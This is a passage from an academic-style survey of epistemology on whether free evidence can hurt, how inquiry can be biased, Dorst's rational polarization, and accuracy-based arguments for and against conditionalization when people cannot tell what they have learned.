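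Dorst proposed dividing b, the case where both paintings are real, according to which painting you recognise more robustly. If your evidence could distinguish these cases as he supposes, the loss would disappear. Suppose the two halves of b are equally probable, and your evidence leaves open only one of them in a and only the other in c. The probability of b in a and in c then falls to 1/3, so you would decline the bet there and make it only when both paintings are real.

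The variant in which the observer sees odd positions for longer also satisfies positive access and violates nesting. So positive access alone does not guarantee that free evidence is harmless.

### The red wall

The red wall example meets all three conditions, and only negative access fails. The observer's evidence is true whatever colour the wall is. The two possible bodies of evidence are nested, because the only possibility the evidence leaves open when the wall is red is also left open when it is white.

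Suppose the wall has a prior probability of 0.9 of being red, and a bet wins $1 if it is red and loses $10 if it is white. Without looking, one expects to lose 10 cents by betting, so one declines. After looking, one bets if the wall is red and declines if it is white, for an expected gain of 90 cents. If the bet instead loses only $5 when the wall is white, one accepts it whether or not one looks, whatever the colour, so looking makes no difference.

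Looking at the wall cannot reduce the expected value of any choice. If the wall is white, looking leaves the agent's prior probabilities unchanged, so they choose as they would have without looking. If it is red, they choose knowing its colour. An agent facing the white wall may be unable to tell that their evidence doesn't include its colour, and may be mildly akratic, but neither fact lowers the expected value of looking.

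So a failure of negative access alone need not make free evidence harmful. This is less reassuring for people with several sources of information, because even if two independent walls each satisfy the three conditions, the pair has the same structure as the two paintings and so violates nesting.

With many sources, the expected loss can be almost the whole stake. The creature with 10,000 independent ways of learning facts is close to certain that they have all worked whenever exactly one has failed. If it can bet $1 at even odds that they have all worked, it wins in 100 worlds, loses in 10,000 and declines in one, so following its evidence has an expected value of about −$0.98.

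### Trust and the value of evidence

Geanakoplos's conditions closely resemble those that Trust imposes on models with a single known prior, and Dorst proves that this is no coincidence. He adapts Good's idea into a principle he calls Value. According to Value, people should expect the option that their evidence favours, whatever it is, to be at least as good as any particular option they could name. This applies both to the evidence they already have and to any better-informed evidence they might gather. The principle concerns only the value of taking the favoured option, not the effort of identifying it or the risk of getting it wrong.

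Value implies Trust in every model. Suppose Trust fails, so that before looking, your confidence in some claim, conditional on your new evidence supporting it to at least degree t, is less than t. Consider a bet that loses t if the claim is false and wins slightly more than 1 − t if it is true. Your new evidence will favour the bet whenever it supports the claim to at least degree t. But before looking, you expect to lose the bet in those cases, so you would prefer not to follow the evidence.

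The converse holds when people know which prior to use and are uncertain only about what evidence they have. In these models, Trust and Value are equivalent, provided that Trust also covers better-informed evidence. The case of a, b and c shows why this condition matters. Someone who has looked and leaves open a and b satisfies Trust with respect to their present evidence. Trust fails only for someone who has not yet looked. They know that the evidence will support b to at least degree 1/2 in every world, but they are only 1/3 confident of b.

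Dorst arrived at Trust by working through puzzles about higher-order uncertainty and only later came across Geanakoplos's theorem. He thinks this convergence makes Trust more plausible, and it is some evidence that Trust is not an arbitrary way of weakening Reflection. But one half of the equivalence is less surprising, because when Trust fails, a person's confidence already differs from what the evidence would support, and a suitable bet turns that difference into an expected loss.

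Outside these models, Trust is not enough for Value, as the counterexample with three candidate experts showed. Dorst and colleagues prove that, in general, Value is equivalent to Total Trust. They describe this kind of deference as preferring to give the expert power of attorney over one's decisions.

### Rejecting the clock

One response to the losing bet is that free evidence cannot hurt, so Williamson must have misdescribed the observer's evidence. Dorst's case for treating evidence as a guide and Salow's argument that people cannot deliberately bias their own inquiries both support this response.

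Ahmed and Salow reply that it is natural to think one can always tell what one's evidence is, but also natural to think that a glance at an unmarked dial gives the evidence Williamson describes. Without trying to settle which is right, they argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on a disputed claim about perception. Appealing to the theorem cannot settle the dispute, because its proof assumes that the possible bodies of evidence do not overlap. Those who reject the clock example must instead rely on the intuition that free evidence never hurts.

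They also need another account of what the observer learns. The small dial is easy to criticize because its observer has a fixed margin for error, but making the model more realistic does not remove the problem. In Williamson's model with apparent positions, when the hand appears d steps from its actual position, the observer knows only that it is within 5 + d steps of where it appears. For a given appearance, the possible bodies of evidence are true and nested, but positive access fails.

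Suppose all positions are equally likely given the appearance, and a bet wins $5 if the appearance is exactly five steps out and loses $1 otherwise. When the appearance is accurate, the evidence leaves eleven positions open, and the bet wins at two of them. Its expected value on the evidence is (10 − 9)/11, or about 9 cents, so the observer takes it. When the appearance is one step out, thirteen positions are open, and the expected value is (10 − 11)/13, or about −8 cents. For larger errors it is even lower. The observer therefore takes the bet only when the appearance is accurate, in which case it loses $1.

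On Stalnaker's definition of knowledge, the observer would know that the hand is within five steps of its apparent position whenever that is true. All three of Geanakoplos's conditions would hold. The observer would take the bet whenever the error was five steps or less, and would gain on average. Stalnaker's definition therefore gives defenders of Value the result they want, but it has the drawback of allowing knowledge without a margin for error.

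### Accepting that free evidence can hurt

Those who think that seeing requires a margin for error can accept the losing bet. They may also have broader reasons to deny that people can always tell what their evidence is. Das notes in the handout *externalism and value of information* that some philosophers think escaping scepticism requires externalism about evidence.

Looking at the dial is still worthwhile before some bets. It has an expected value of $1 before an even-odds bet on which half of the dial the hand is in, because the evidence on that question always favours the truth. An observer who understands the set-up can look before that bet and refuse to look before a bet on "odd" or "even".

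This reply works only for people who can still avoid looking. Someone who has already seen the dial cannot return to their earlier state of mind, and following their present evidence will make them lose. Someone who is about to see the dial, and knows they will then follow their evidence, should be willing to pay up to a dollar to have their eyes covered. Williamson can consistently accept these results, but he then has to say that being rational sometimes means following evidence one knew in advance would be misleading.

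### Revising Good's advice

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing the advice to look before you leap with a principle they call Conditionality. According to this principle, a rational person will make their action depend on the true answer to any question whenever they can freely do so. Making an action depend on the answer means choosing among all the ways it could vary with the answer, including not varying at all.

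For example, suppose you can bet on heads or tails for the next toss of a coin that may be biased. You can also program a computer to place the bet according to what the coin is made of, which you never need to learn yourself. You might instruct it to bet on heads if the coin is copper and tails otherwise, or to bet on heads whatever the coin is made of. Since the computer can carry out any choice you could have made without it, you cannot expect to do worse by using it. The proof requires only that you rank the available options consistently.

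Conditionality concerns questions because their complete answers never overlap, and instructions with overlapping conditions can conflict. For example, someone who intends to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive cannot carry out both intentions when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser.

On the dial, a device that detected the hand's position and placed the right bet would win a dollar every time. Looking also makes the observer's bet depend on the hand's position, but the observer picks the losing bet. A friend who knew the set-up and saw the observer's bet would know whether the hand was at an odd position, and could win by making the opposite bet. The observer loses because they cannot use this information about their own evidence.

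Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two assumptions. The first is that every observation completely answers some question, which is false in the dial case. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing in advance how to respond to each answer. This second assumption fails for people with some attitudes to risk, even when they know exactly what they have learned.

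Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D to C because D is certain to pay. Suppose they can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is not, A and C offer the same prospects, and so do B and D. They can no longer prefer both A to B and D to C, so in at least one choice they will be willing to take a gamble they had rejected. If the number is above 11, the information does not improve either choice, because A and B pay the same, as do C and D. In at least one of the choices, they should therefore prefer not to learn it. Expected utility theory forbids this pattern of preferences, but several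 rival theories of rational choice permit it.

Conditionality is compatible with both the dial and the Allais preferences, but it is much less useful than Good's advice, because someone deciding whether to look has to know whether looking will make their choice depend on the facts in a good way. Geanakoplos's conditions give more guidance, since they guarantee that looking will not hurt whatever the choice is, but one still has to know that they hold.

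## Inquiry that can be expected to favour one answer

People sometimes hesitate to investigate a question because they care what the answer is. Someone who would love to learn that their colleagues like them may prefer not to learn that their colleagues don't. Salow asks whether such a person could inquire in a way likely to support the answer they want, without deceiving themselves. He argues that nobody can knowingly do this, and that this is a strong reason to accept both access principles.

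### Measuring bias

Salow measures the bias of an inquiry by the evidence it yields, not by the beliefs people end up with. If someone prints the case for a claim in clean type and the case against it in Comic Sans, readers may be more likely to believe the claim, but the fonts don't change their evidence.

An inquiry is biased towards p if the expected change in the support for p is positive, biased against p if it is negative, and unbiased if it is zero. The change for each possible result is the support for p afterwards minus the support for p beforehand. The expected change is the average of these differences, weighted by how probable each result is on one's initial evidence.

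An inquiry that is certain to settle the question is unbiased. If p starts with probability x, its support has probability x of rising by 1 − x and probability 1 − x of falling by x. The expected change is therefore x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0.

Salow excludes two easy ways of manufacturing evidence. People can take up smoking and so give themselves evidence that they will develop lung cancer, but only because smoking itself bears on whether they will. They can also ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, but this works only if they forget having asked.

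### Why reading one side is not enough

Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that readers who know how they chose their books must take that selection into account. Similarly, a juror who hears only the prosecution knows in advance that it will present incriminating facts. If those facts are no stronger than the juror expected, they give no further reason to think the defendant guilty.

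The same is true of someone who reads a creationist book in order to doubt evolution. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident of evolution, and 80 per cent confident that the book will describe a fossil that is hard to explain. If finding the fossil would lower their confidence in evolution to 94 per cent, not finding it must raise that confidence to 99 per cent, so that the average, weighted by probability, remains 95 per cent (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.95).

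Choosing when to stop does not help either. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and someone tosses it until heads are ahead. Heads are certain to get ahead eventually, but the result may still favour fairness, as 50 heads and 49 tails would.

One-sided reading may still change what people believe, since they often fail to allow for how their evidence was selected. But this failure is a mistake about the evidence they have, so it does not count as biased inquiry in Salow's sense.

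### Fishing for compliments

If negative access fails, the red wall example offers a more promising method. Before you look, the probability that the wall is red is 0.9. Looking raises it to 1 if the wall is red and leaves it at 0.9 if the wall is white. The expected probability after looking is therefore 0.99, which is 0.09 higher than before, so looking is biased towards "red".

To exploit this, you find a white wall and a friend who knows whether you are popular. The friend paints the wall red if you are, and otherwise shines a red light on it. If you are popular, you look and see a red wall, which gives you conclusive evidence of your popularity. If you are not, looking leaves your evidence about your popularity unchanged. Looking can therefore strengthen your support for the answer you want but cannot weaken it.

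Salow finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. You know in advance that the wall will look red whatever your friend does. He concludes that the most you ever learn about a wall's colour by looking at it is that it appears red, although he admits that he cannot explain how to accept this while avoiding scepticism.

An externalist could reply that the arrangement changes your evidence, because it gives you a reason to distrust the light. Salow answers that we can make it extremely unlikely that you are unpopular, so that you have no more reason to distrust the light than you would when looking at an ordinary wall. He adds that an ordinary look is already biased towards the claim that the wall is the colour it looks.

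The unmarked clock allows a similar trick. Suppose you can tell where the hand is to within one minute. Your friend sets it to 53 minutes if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule out any of the three positions. If it is at 52, you can rule out 54 but not 53, which eliminates one of the two possibilities in which you are unpopular. Likewise, if it is at 54, you can rule out 52 but not 53. You therefore gain evidence that you are popular only if you are unpopular.

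Salow blocks the reply that you should not become more confident in these cases because you can't tell that you have received any evidence. He does so with a scheme that is certain to succeed. Suppose you can recognise a real bird call but cannot recognise a good imitation as fake. If you are popular, your friend presents a red wall and a real bird call. If not, your friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an illusion. If you are popular, you can rule out both illusions. If you are not, you can still rule out one, because either the wall is red or the bird call is real. You know beforehand that, either way, you will get evidence that you are popular, so it would be strange to end up no more confident of it.

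### The general connection with access

Salow then argues that biased inquiry is possible if and only if access can fail. When access fails, a person's current evidence may already differ from their estimate of what it supports. To isolate what the inquiry adds, he compares expected support now with expected support later. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the bodies of evidence one might have now and F₁, …, Fₘ those one might have after inquiring. If Pr is probability on one's present evidence and P(p | E) is the degree to which E supports p, an unbiased inquiry satisfies

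Σᵢ Pr(one now has Eᵢ) × P(p | Eᵢ) = Σⱼ Pr(one will have Fⱼ) × P(p | Fⱼ).

Suppose evidence is always true, one forgets nothing, and both access principles hold. The possible later bodies of evidence form a partition, and one will have Fⱼ exactly when Fⱼ is true. The right-hand side averages the probability of p over the cells of this partition, which gives p's current probability. The left-hand side also equals p's current probability, because access makes one certain what one's present evidence is, so the inquiry is unbiased.

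For the other direction, suppose access fails. Then some pair of possibilities has the structure of the wall case, or some trio has the structure of the clock case. Let w be the red-wall possibility or the middle position of the hand. If someone knows beforehand only that they are in one of these two or three possibilities, the expected support for w after they look is higher than its support before, whatever the prior weights, provided none is zero. They can therefore bias an inquiry towards any claim they like by arranging for it to be true at w and false at the others.

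This second half is a recipe rather than a strict entailment, because someone who is certain to learn nothing cannot have a biased inquiry, even if access fails for them. The recipe also requires that people can know the set-up in advance without changing what they would learn in each possibility, which externalists may deny. Salow suspects that one could explain without the access principles why biased inquiry is impossible, as long as rational people must always be certain that they satisfy those principles. His elusive externalism develops that idea.

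### Bias without harm

An inquiry can be biased and still improve decisions. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you are popular, and someone offers to sell you a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if you are. Without inquiring, you would decline. The table compares Salow's three schemes, assuming that you follow your evidence.

| Scheme | Support for popularity if you are popular | Support if you are not | Expected support | Expected gain from looking |
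|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wall | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | $0.20 |
| Clock | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 | −$0.30 |
| Wall and bird call | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | −$0.10 |

All three schemes are biased towards popularity. But with the wall, the support rises only when the claim is true, so you buy the ticket only when it wins. This scheme meets Geanakoplos's conditions, so looking is harmless for every other choice too. In the other two, your evidence leads you to buy tickets that, before looking, you would expect to lose money on.

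Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts that biased inquiry is possible but does not think it is always tolerable. He uses a stricter definition, on which a way of updating is biased towards a claim only if the person can be certain beforehand that it will raise their confidence in the claim. Updating in the red wall case is not biased in this sense, because one's confidence stays the same when the wall is white.

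His main example has the same structure as the wall and the bird call. You are 0.99 confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood, and you give 0.005 each to the possibilities that trick lighting misleads your sight and that perfume misleads your sense of smell. If both senses work, inspecting the wall raises your confidence to 1. If one fails, your confidence rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. You must choose between a guaranteed 99.25 cents and a gamble that pays a dollar if the wall is both red and sandalwood. Before inspecting the wall you prefer the guaranteed sum, but afterwards you will always prefer the gamble. Given your current confidence, you would therefore do better not to inspect it.

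Das proves that every inquiry biased in his sense is harmful for some choice. His proof uses a choice between a certain amount and a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. The certain amount is halfway between your present confidence in the claim and the lowest confidence you might have after the inquiry. You now prefer the certain amount, but you know that you will prefer the bet after the inquiry.

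One could try to preserve negative access by allowing evidence to be false, so that "the wall is red" is part of one's evidence even when the wall is white. Das shows that this makes the problem worse, because looking at the wall would then raise one's confidence that it is red to 1, whatever its colour. Restricting evidence to one's own experiences may not help either. Someone who expects scalding water may briefly mistake an ice-cold sensation for a hot one, and two sensations that one can misjudge independently would recreate the sandalwood case. Das concludes that every way of preserving the value of free evidence has a drawback.

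### Predictable polarization

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) is inspired by Salow's argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants to explain why people can often predict how their opinions will change. A student who leaves for a liberal university may expect to become more liberal, even though choosing the university is no evidence about, say, whether guns make people safer. If both access principles held and people knew what each body of evidence supported, nobody could rationally expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. Dorst explains such predictable changes by appeal to ambiguous evidence, his term for evidence that makes higher-order uncertainty rational. He proves that if an update on such evidence is expected to improve every decision, one can expect it to favour some claim.

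His model is a word search. If a fair coin lands heads, Haley sees a string of letters and blanks that can be completed to form an English word, such as P_A_ET ("planet"). If it lands tails, she sees a string that can't. She has seven seconds to look for a word. Suppose that when there is one, she finds it half the time.

| What happens | Probability | Standard confidence in heads | Dorst's rational confidence in heads |
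|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

On the standard treatment, she learns in the first two cases only that she did not find a word, and her expected confidence in heads stays at 1/2. Dorst thinks she should also respond to subtle signs that a string is "word-like", even though she cannot be certain whether they are present. Her expected confidence in heads is then 7/12, or about 58 per cent. His version is at least as accurate as the standard one in every case, and more accurate when she misses a word.

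A single search produces only a modest drift, but if Haley does many, she can predict that she will become very confident that more than half the coins landed heads, a claim she now thinks only 50 per cent likely. Dorst acknowledges that she cannot expect the whole series to improve her decisions. He therefore asks only that each step improve her decisions about how the searches and coin tosses come out, and lets her forget the letters after each search. Each step is then worth taking by her own estimate at the time, though she would have rejected the series as a whole.

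Dorst applies the model to people who look for flaws in studies they disagree with. Finding a flaw is like finding a word, because it tells people how to respond, whereas a failed search leaves them unsure. If people are better at spotting flaws in studies they disagree with, they may reasonably spend more time on those studies, and the opinions of two groups can diverge even though both are trying to be accurate. Dorst found this pattern in computer simulations, but they assume that people respond rationally to each search.

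### The word-completion experiment

Dorst tested the idea in a preregistered experiment with 228 participants, a number inferred from the reported statistics. "Headsers" saw strings with solutions when a coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" saw them when it landed tails. Each participant saw evidence about four tosses and reported their confidence in heads.

A comparison group saw marbles drawn from urns. For Headsers, the urn held one black and one red marble if the coin landed heads, and two red marbles if it landed tails. A black marble proved heads, while a red one lowered the probability of heads to 1/3. This evidence was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, so the comparison tested whether people's opinions diverge merely because they underreact to weak evidence.

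In the word-search condition, Headsers ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7 per cent and Tailsers with 36.3 per cent. The gap of about 21 points (95 per cent confidence interval: 16 to 27) is large, at roughly 1.6 standard deviations. The urn groups also moved apart, but their gap was smaller by 7 to 23 points (95 per cent confidence interval).

The word searches did polarize people, and weak evidence alone does not account for it. It is much less clear that the polarization was rational. The forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes Dorst's explanation, and there is a simpler one. Suppose Haley finds half the words that exist but thinks she finds only a quarter. After a failed search, the standard calculation would leave her 3/7 confident of heads, and her average confidence over many trials would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/7, or about 57 per cent. An experimenter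 who knew her real success rate could predict this drift, but she could not, since by her own estimate the average would stay at 50 per cent. Dorst's urn condition does not exclude this explanation, because participants who believe what they are told about the marbles cannot make the same mistake.

Dorst concedes that the experiment shows only that he could predict the polarization, not that the participants could. One could separate the two explanations by asking participants beforehand how often they expect to find a word that is there and what average confidence they expect to report.

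## Updating when one cannot tell what one has learned

The losing bet on the dial and most of the schemes for biased inquiry depend on an assumption about how people respond to evidence. The assumption is conditionalization. Where C is one's confidence and E is what one learns, the rule for any claim q is:

C_new(q) = C_old(q | E) = C_old(q and E) / C_old(E).

Someone who finds these results unacceptable could therefore keep Williamson's account of what the observer learns and reject the rule instead. Whether that is sensible depends on why anyone should conditionalize.

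### The accuracy argument

Greaves and Wallace (2006) defend the rule in *Justifying conditionalisation* because people who follow it can expect to have the most accurate opinions. The squared error used earlier for the dial is a suitable measure of inaccuracy. If you are p confident of a claim, the expected error of adopting confidence x in it is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x = p. Measures with this property are called strictly proper. Under such a measure, coherent people never expect other opinions to be more accurate than their own.

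Suppose you are about to make an observation and must choose a plan that assigns a set of opinions to each proposition you might learn. Suppose also that these propositions divide the worlds into separate cells, and that you will learn whichever one is true. You can then choose the best opinions for each cell separately. Within cell E, the prior probabilities of the worlds are proportional to their probabilities conditional on E. Since the measure is strictly proper, those conditional probabilities are the opinions with the lowest expected error in that cell. Conditionalizing is therefore best in every cell, and so it is the best plan overall.

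Like Good's theorem, this proof requires separate cells. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that it assumes both that the propositions one might learn form a partition and that one is certain that one will learn only truths. Together, these assumptions mean that one is certain, for each such proposition E, that one will learn E if and only if E is true.

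Schoenfield doubts that every rational person must be certain of this. If you turn on the radio, you might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without your learning it. The same problem arises if all you really learn is that the radio reports rain, because the station might broadcast that report while you hear only static. It arises again if you learn only about your own experience, because that experience might include a reporter's British accent and a pause before "Singapore" that you don't notice. Small children also seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts to think about their own experiences.

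### Scoring the dial

On the four-position dial, where the possible bodies of evidence overlap, the effect of conditionalizing on accuracy depends on the question.

The observer starts with a confidence of 1/2 that the hand is at an odd position, which gives a squared error of 1/4 whether or not it is. After conditionalizing, their confidence is 2/3 away from the truth at every position, so their squared error is always (2/3)² = 4/9. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored what they saw.

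For the exact position, we add up the errors for the four claims "it is at 1", "it is at 2" and so on. The prior confidence of 1/4 in each gives a total of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 3/4. After conditionalizing, the observer gives 1/3 to the true position and to each of its neighbours, which totals (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The same look therefore makes the observer more accurate about where the hand is but less accurate about whether its position is odd. With separate cells, conditionalizing could not have raised the expected error on either question.

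The proof fails here for the same reason Good's does. Over the three positions where "4, 1 or 2" is true, a confidence of 1/3 in "odd" has an average error of 2/9. But the observer learns "4, 1 or 2" only at position 1, where the error is 4/9.

### Conditioning on having learned E

Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the strongest thing one learns. Exactly one such proposition is true in each world, even when the propositions one might learn overlap. Schoenfield therefore applies the accuracy argument to these propositions, and proves that the most accurate plan, on learning E, is to condition on L(E) rather than on E. Matthias Hild had proposed the same rule in 1998.

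A version of the Monty Hall problem, which Gallow adapts, shows why the difference matters. Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups and you guess that it is under cup 2. She then lifts one of the other two cups, always choosing an empty one. Suppose she lifts cup 1. If you condition only on "the ball is not under cup 1", your confidence in cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would have risen as much if she had lifted cup 3, so you could have predicted the rise. But if you condition on "Bonnie showed me that cup 1 is empty", your confidence stays at 1/3, because she was certain to lift cup 1 if the ball was under cup 3 but had only an even chance of lifting it if the ball was under cup 2.

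People who can tell which cup they have seen reach this answer under either rule, because their evidence includes what Bonnie showed them. The rules give different answers only for people who cannot tell what they have learned. Gallow points out that someone in that position who conditions on E could be made arbitrarily confident of any claim. If a friend arranges repeated trials in which the ball is under cup 2 exactly when the claim is true, that person's confidence in the claim rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

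On the dial, the observer learns "4, 1 or 2" only when the hand is at 1. Conditioning on having learned this makes them certain that the hand is at 1, with zero error on both questions, even though they cannot tell 1 from 2.

Schoenfield argues that if the rational way to update is the one with the greatest expected accuracy, then anyone who learns E must become certain that they learned E. She does not claim that people ought to update this way. The result also holds if facts other than what one has learned determine rational opinion. Whatever those facts are, a rational person must be certain of them exactly when they obtain. Schoenfield thinks that rationality requires this kind of infallibility if and only if it requires maximizing expected accuracy, so philosophers who accept anti-luminosity have a reason to reject the accuracy requirement.

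### Whether anyone could follow the rule

Bronfman (2014), in *Conditionalization and not Knowing that One Knows*, argues that conditionalization goes wrong if people can gain knowledge without being in a position to know that they have gained it. But according to Schoenfield, Bronfman also rejects a rule similar to hers, because he thinks we should compare only procedures that a person can competently carry out. The observer of the dial is not in a position to know that they have learned "4, 1 or 2", so they arguably cannot carry out an instruction to condition on having learned it.

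Schoenfield replies, first, that people can be wrong about what they can carry out. Suppose a mother reasonably believes that whatever she sees, she will be certain that her child is the best player on the team. If her options depended on this belief, she would be required to be certain that her child was the best, even if she later turned out to be able to see that the child was mediocre. Schoenfield's second reply is that the accuracy argument concerns ideal processing of information. We already expect ideal reasoners to be certain of everything that E entails, however hard the deduction. Moving from E to L(E) is likewise just an operation on the proposition learned.

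The second reply is less convincing in the dial case. L(E) does not follow from E, since it is false in some worlds where E is true, so becoming certain of L(E) requires more than working out what follows from E. Still, the observer would succeed if they responded to each body of evidence with perfect reliability, and it is fair to ask why someone who cannot respond that reliably should be able to conditionalize.

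Isaacs and Russell (2022) press this question in *Updating Without Evidence*. In the dial example, conditionalizing also requires different opinions at each position, so an observer who sometimes responds at position 1 as if the hand were at 2 will fail to conditionalize just as often as they fail to follow Schoenfield's rule. We also cannot restrict attention to rules that such an observer is sure to follow. Such a rule would have to assign the same opinions to neighbouring positions, and therefore to every position, so the observer could never learn anything by looking.

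The objection that Schoenfield's rule cannot be followed is therefore not yet an argument for conditionalizing. In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to the standard picture of updating, in which people are certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if it is false. In another post, Schwarz reports Gallow's suggestion that conditioning on having one's evidence would be the best process someone could adopt if they were perfectly sensitive to that evidence. A defence of any other process has to take imperfect sensitivity into account.

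### Planning for slips

Isaacs and Russell do this by scoring plans by what people would actually do if they adopted them. In their clock example, an observer who tries to follow a rule guesses where the hand is and adopts the opinions the rule assigns to that position. The guess is equally likely to be right, one step too low or one step too high. The table applies this model to the four-position dial.

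| Plan | Expected error on exact position | Expected error on "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the look | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Condition on E, never slipping | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Condition on having learned E, never slipping | 0 | 0 |
| Condition on E, slipping two times in three | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Condition on having learned E, slipping two times in three | 4/3 | 2/3 |

On both questions, planning to conditionalize is better for this observer than ignoring the look. It is also the best plan available. If they guess position 1, the hand is equally likely to be at 4, 1 or 2, and conditionalizing gives each position a confidence of 1/3. Planning to be certain of the true position is the worst plan in the table, because two times in three they will be certain of a false position.

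Slips make the observer more accurate about "odd". If the hand is at 4, "odd" is false, and an observer who follows the plan correctly is 2/3 confident of it. An observer who slips and responds as if the hand were at 1 is only 1/3 confident of it. The defence of conditionalizing therefore applies to someone who plans to conditionalize and usually fails.

It also depends on how often they slip. In Gallow's version of the dial, experience "teaches" the observer the exact position, but they may respond to the wrong lesson. He compares this to a person with shaky hands who sees a number on a screen and tries to press the matching button, each button giving them a different set of opinions. They cannot choose which button they will press, but they can choose in advance what each button will do. If U(e) is the proposition that one responds as if experience had taught e, and T(f) is the proposition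 that it really taught f, his rule is

C_e(q) = the sum, over each possible lesson f, of C(q | T(f)) × C(T(f) | U(e)).

One works out how likely each lesson is, given that one responds in this way, and averages the opinions appropriate to each lesson, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the observer responds correctly 80 per cent of the time and is one step out 10 per cent of the time in each direction. Someone who responds as if the hand were at 2 should then be 80 per cent confident that it is there and 10 per cent confident of each neighbouring position. The expected error is 0.34 on the exact position and 0.16 on "odd", compared with 0.75 and 0.25 for ignoring the look.

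On the dial, this rule includes the other two as special cases. It makes the observer certain of the true position if they never slip, as Schoenfield's rule does, and gives the same confidence as conditionalizing if they slip two times in three. At slip rates between these, it does better than either. Of the other two rules, Schoenfield's is more accurate on both questions if the observer slips less than one time in three, and conditionalizing is if they slip more often.

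This calculation illustrates a problem that Schultheis raises for externalists in *Accurate Updating*. They seem to have to give up either conditionalization or the idea that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy. Schultheis thinks the usual argument for this dilemma relies on assumptions externalists can reject, but offers a new argument that does not. People who are confident enough that they would succeed in conditioning on having learned E, if they adopted that rule, will expect a modified version of the rule to be more accurate than conditionalization. Externalists cannot avoid the dilemma just by pointing out that people occasionally fail to follow the rules they adopt.

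Gallow's rule keeps some of what externalists want, since people may still be unable to tell exactly what they have become entitled to be certain of. The observer who responds as if the hand were at 2 is certain only that it is not at 4, and their possible certainties at different positions overlap. But their expected later confidence in any claim always equals their present confidence, so they cannot bias their inquiries. In other cases, the rule leaves people certain of nothing new. If you see a cloth in dim light, you might end up 70 per cent confident that it is blue, 20 per cent that it is violet and 10 per cent that it is green. Here Gallow's rule agrees with the generalization of conditionalization that Richard Jeffrey proposed for such experiences.

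The rule's results are harder to accept when people notice their own responses. In the 80 per cent case, an observer who has responded as if the hand were at 2 is only 66 per cent confident that they responded that way. If they then notice that they did and condition on this, their confidence that the hand is at 2 rises to 64/66, or about 97 per cent, although such responses are right only 80 per cent of the time. The rule therefore suits people who cannot observe their own opinions but needs a supplement for those who can. Gallow also has no advice for people who might form opinions they had not planned to have in any situation.

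### When slips run one way

The case for conditionalizing is weaker when only negative access fails. In Isaacs and Russell's example, you are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognise your friend. When a stranger comes in, you cannot tell that it isn't your friend, and half the time you respond as you would to your friend. This example has the same structure as the red wall, except that you may now respond wrongly.

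Suppose you plan to conditionalize, so that you become certain it is your friend when it is, and remain 1/2 confident when it is not. If it is your friend, your error is 0. If it is a stranger, half the time you are wrongly certain it is your friend, for an error of 1, and half the time you remain 1/2 confident, for an error of 1/4. Your expected error is 5/16, which is worse than the 1/4 you would get by ignoring the person's face.

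The most accurate plan is to be 2/3 confident that it is your friend when it is your friend, and certain that it is a stranger when it is a stranger. You respond as if to your friend three times in four, and it is your friend in two thirds of those cases. You respond as if to a stranger only when it is one. The expected error of this plan is 1/6. So the earlier result that looking at the red wall never hurts holds only for people who follow their evidence without slips.

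Isaacs and Russell acknowledge that it is strange for the best plan to recommend less confidence when you discriminate well than when you discriminate badly. Williamson could accept their calculation and still deny that it settles what to believe. When you recognise your friend, you know who it is, and a confidence of 2/3 does not reflect that knowledge. On his view, the opinions that the best plan recommends may differ from those that your evidence supports when the time comes. The same distinction matters for whether a person who misapplies a good rule has done wrong or merely has an excuse.

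### Which plans a rational person must carry out

Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, defends conditionalization without any assumptions about slips. He starts from the idea that the best plan is to be certain of every truth and nothing else, whatever the truth turns out to be. Yet nobody is irrational for failing to carry out this plan. An argument from plans therefore needs a further principle about which plans a rational person must implement.

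The argument for conditioning on having learned E relies on plans whose condition is "if I learn E". Zendejas Medina holds that the relevant plans instead have the condition "if E is true", where E is what one has in fact learned. A rational person need not carry out a plan if they haven't learned that its condition holds. This explains why we need not be omniscient, since a person who hasn't learned that the actual world is w does not have to carry out the best plan for w.

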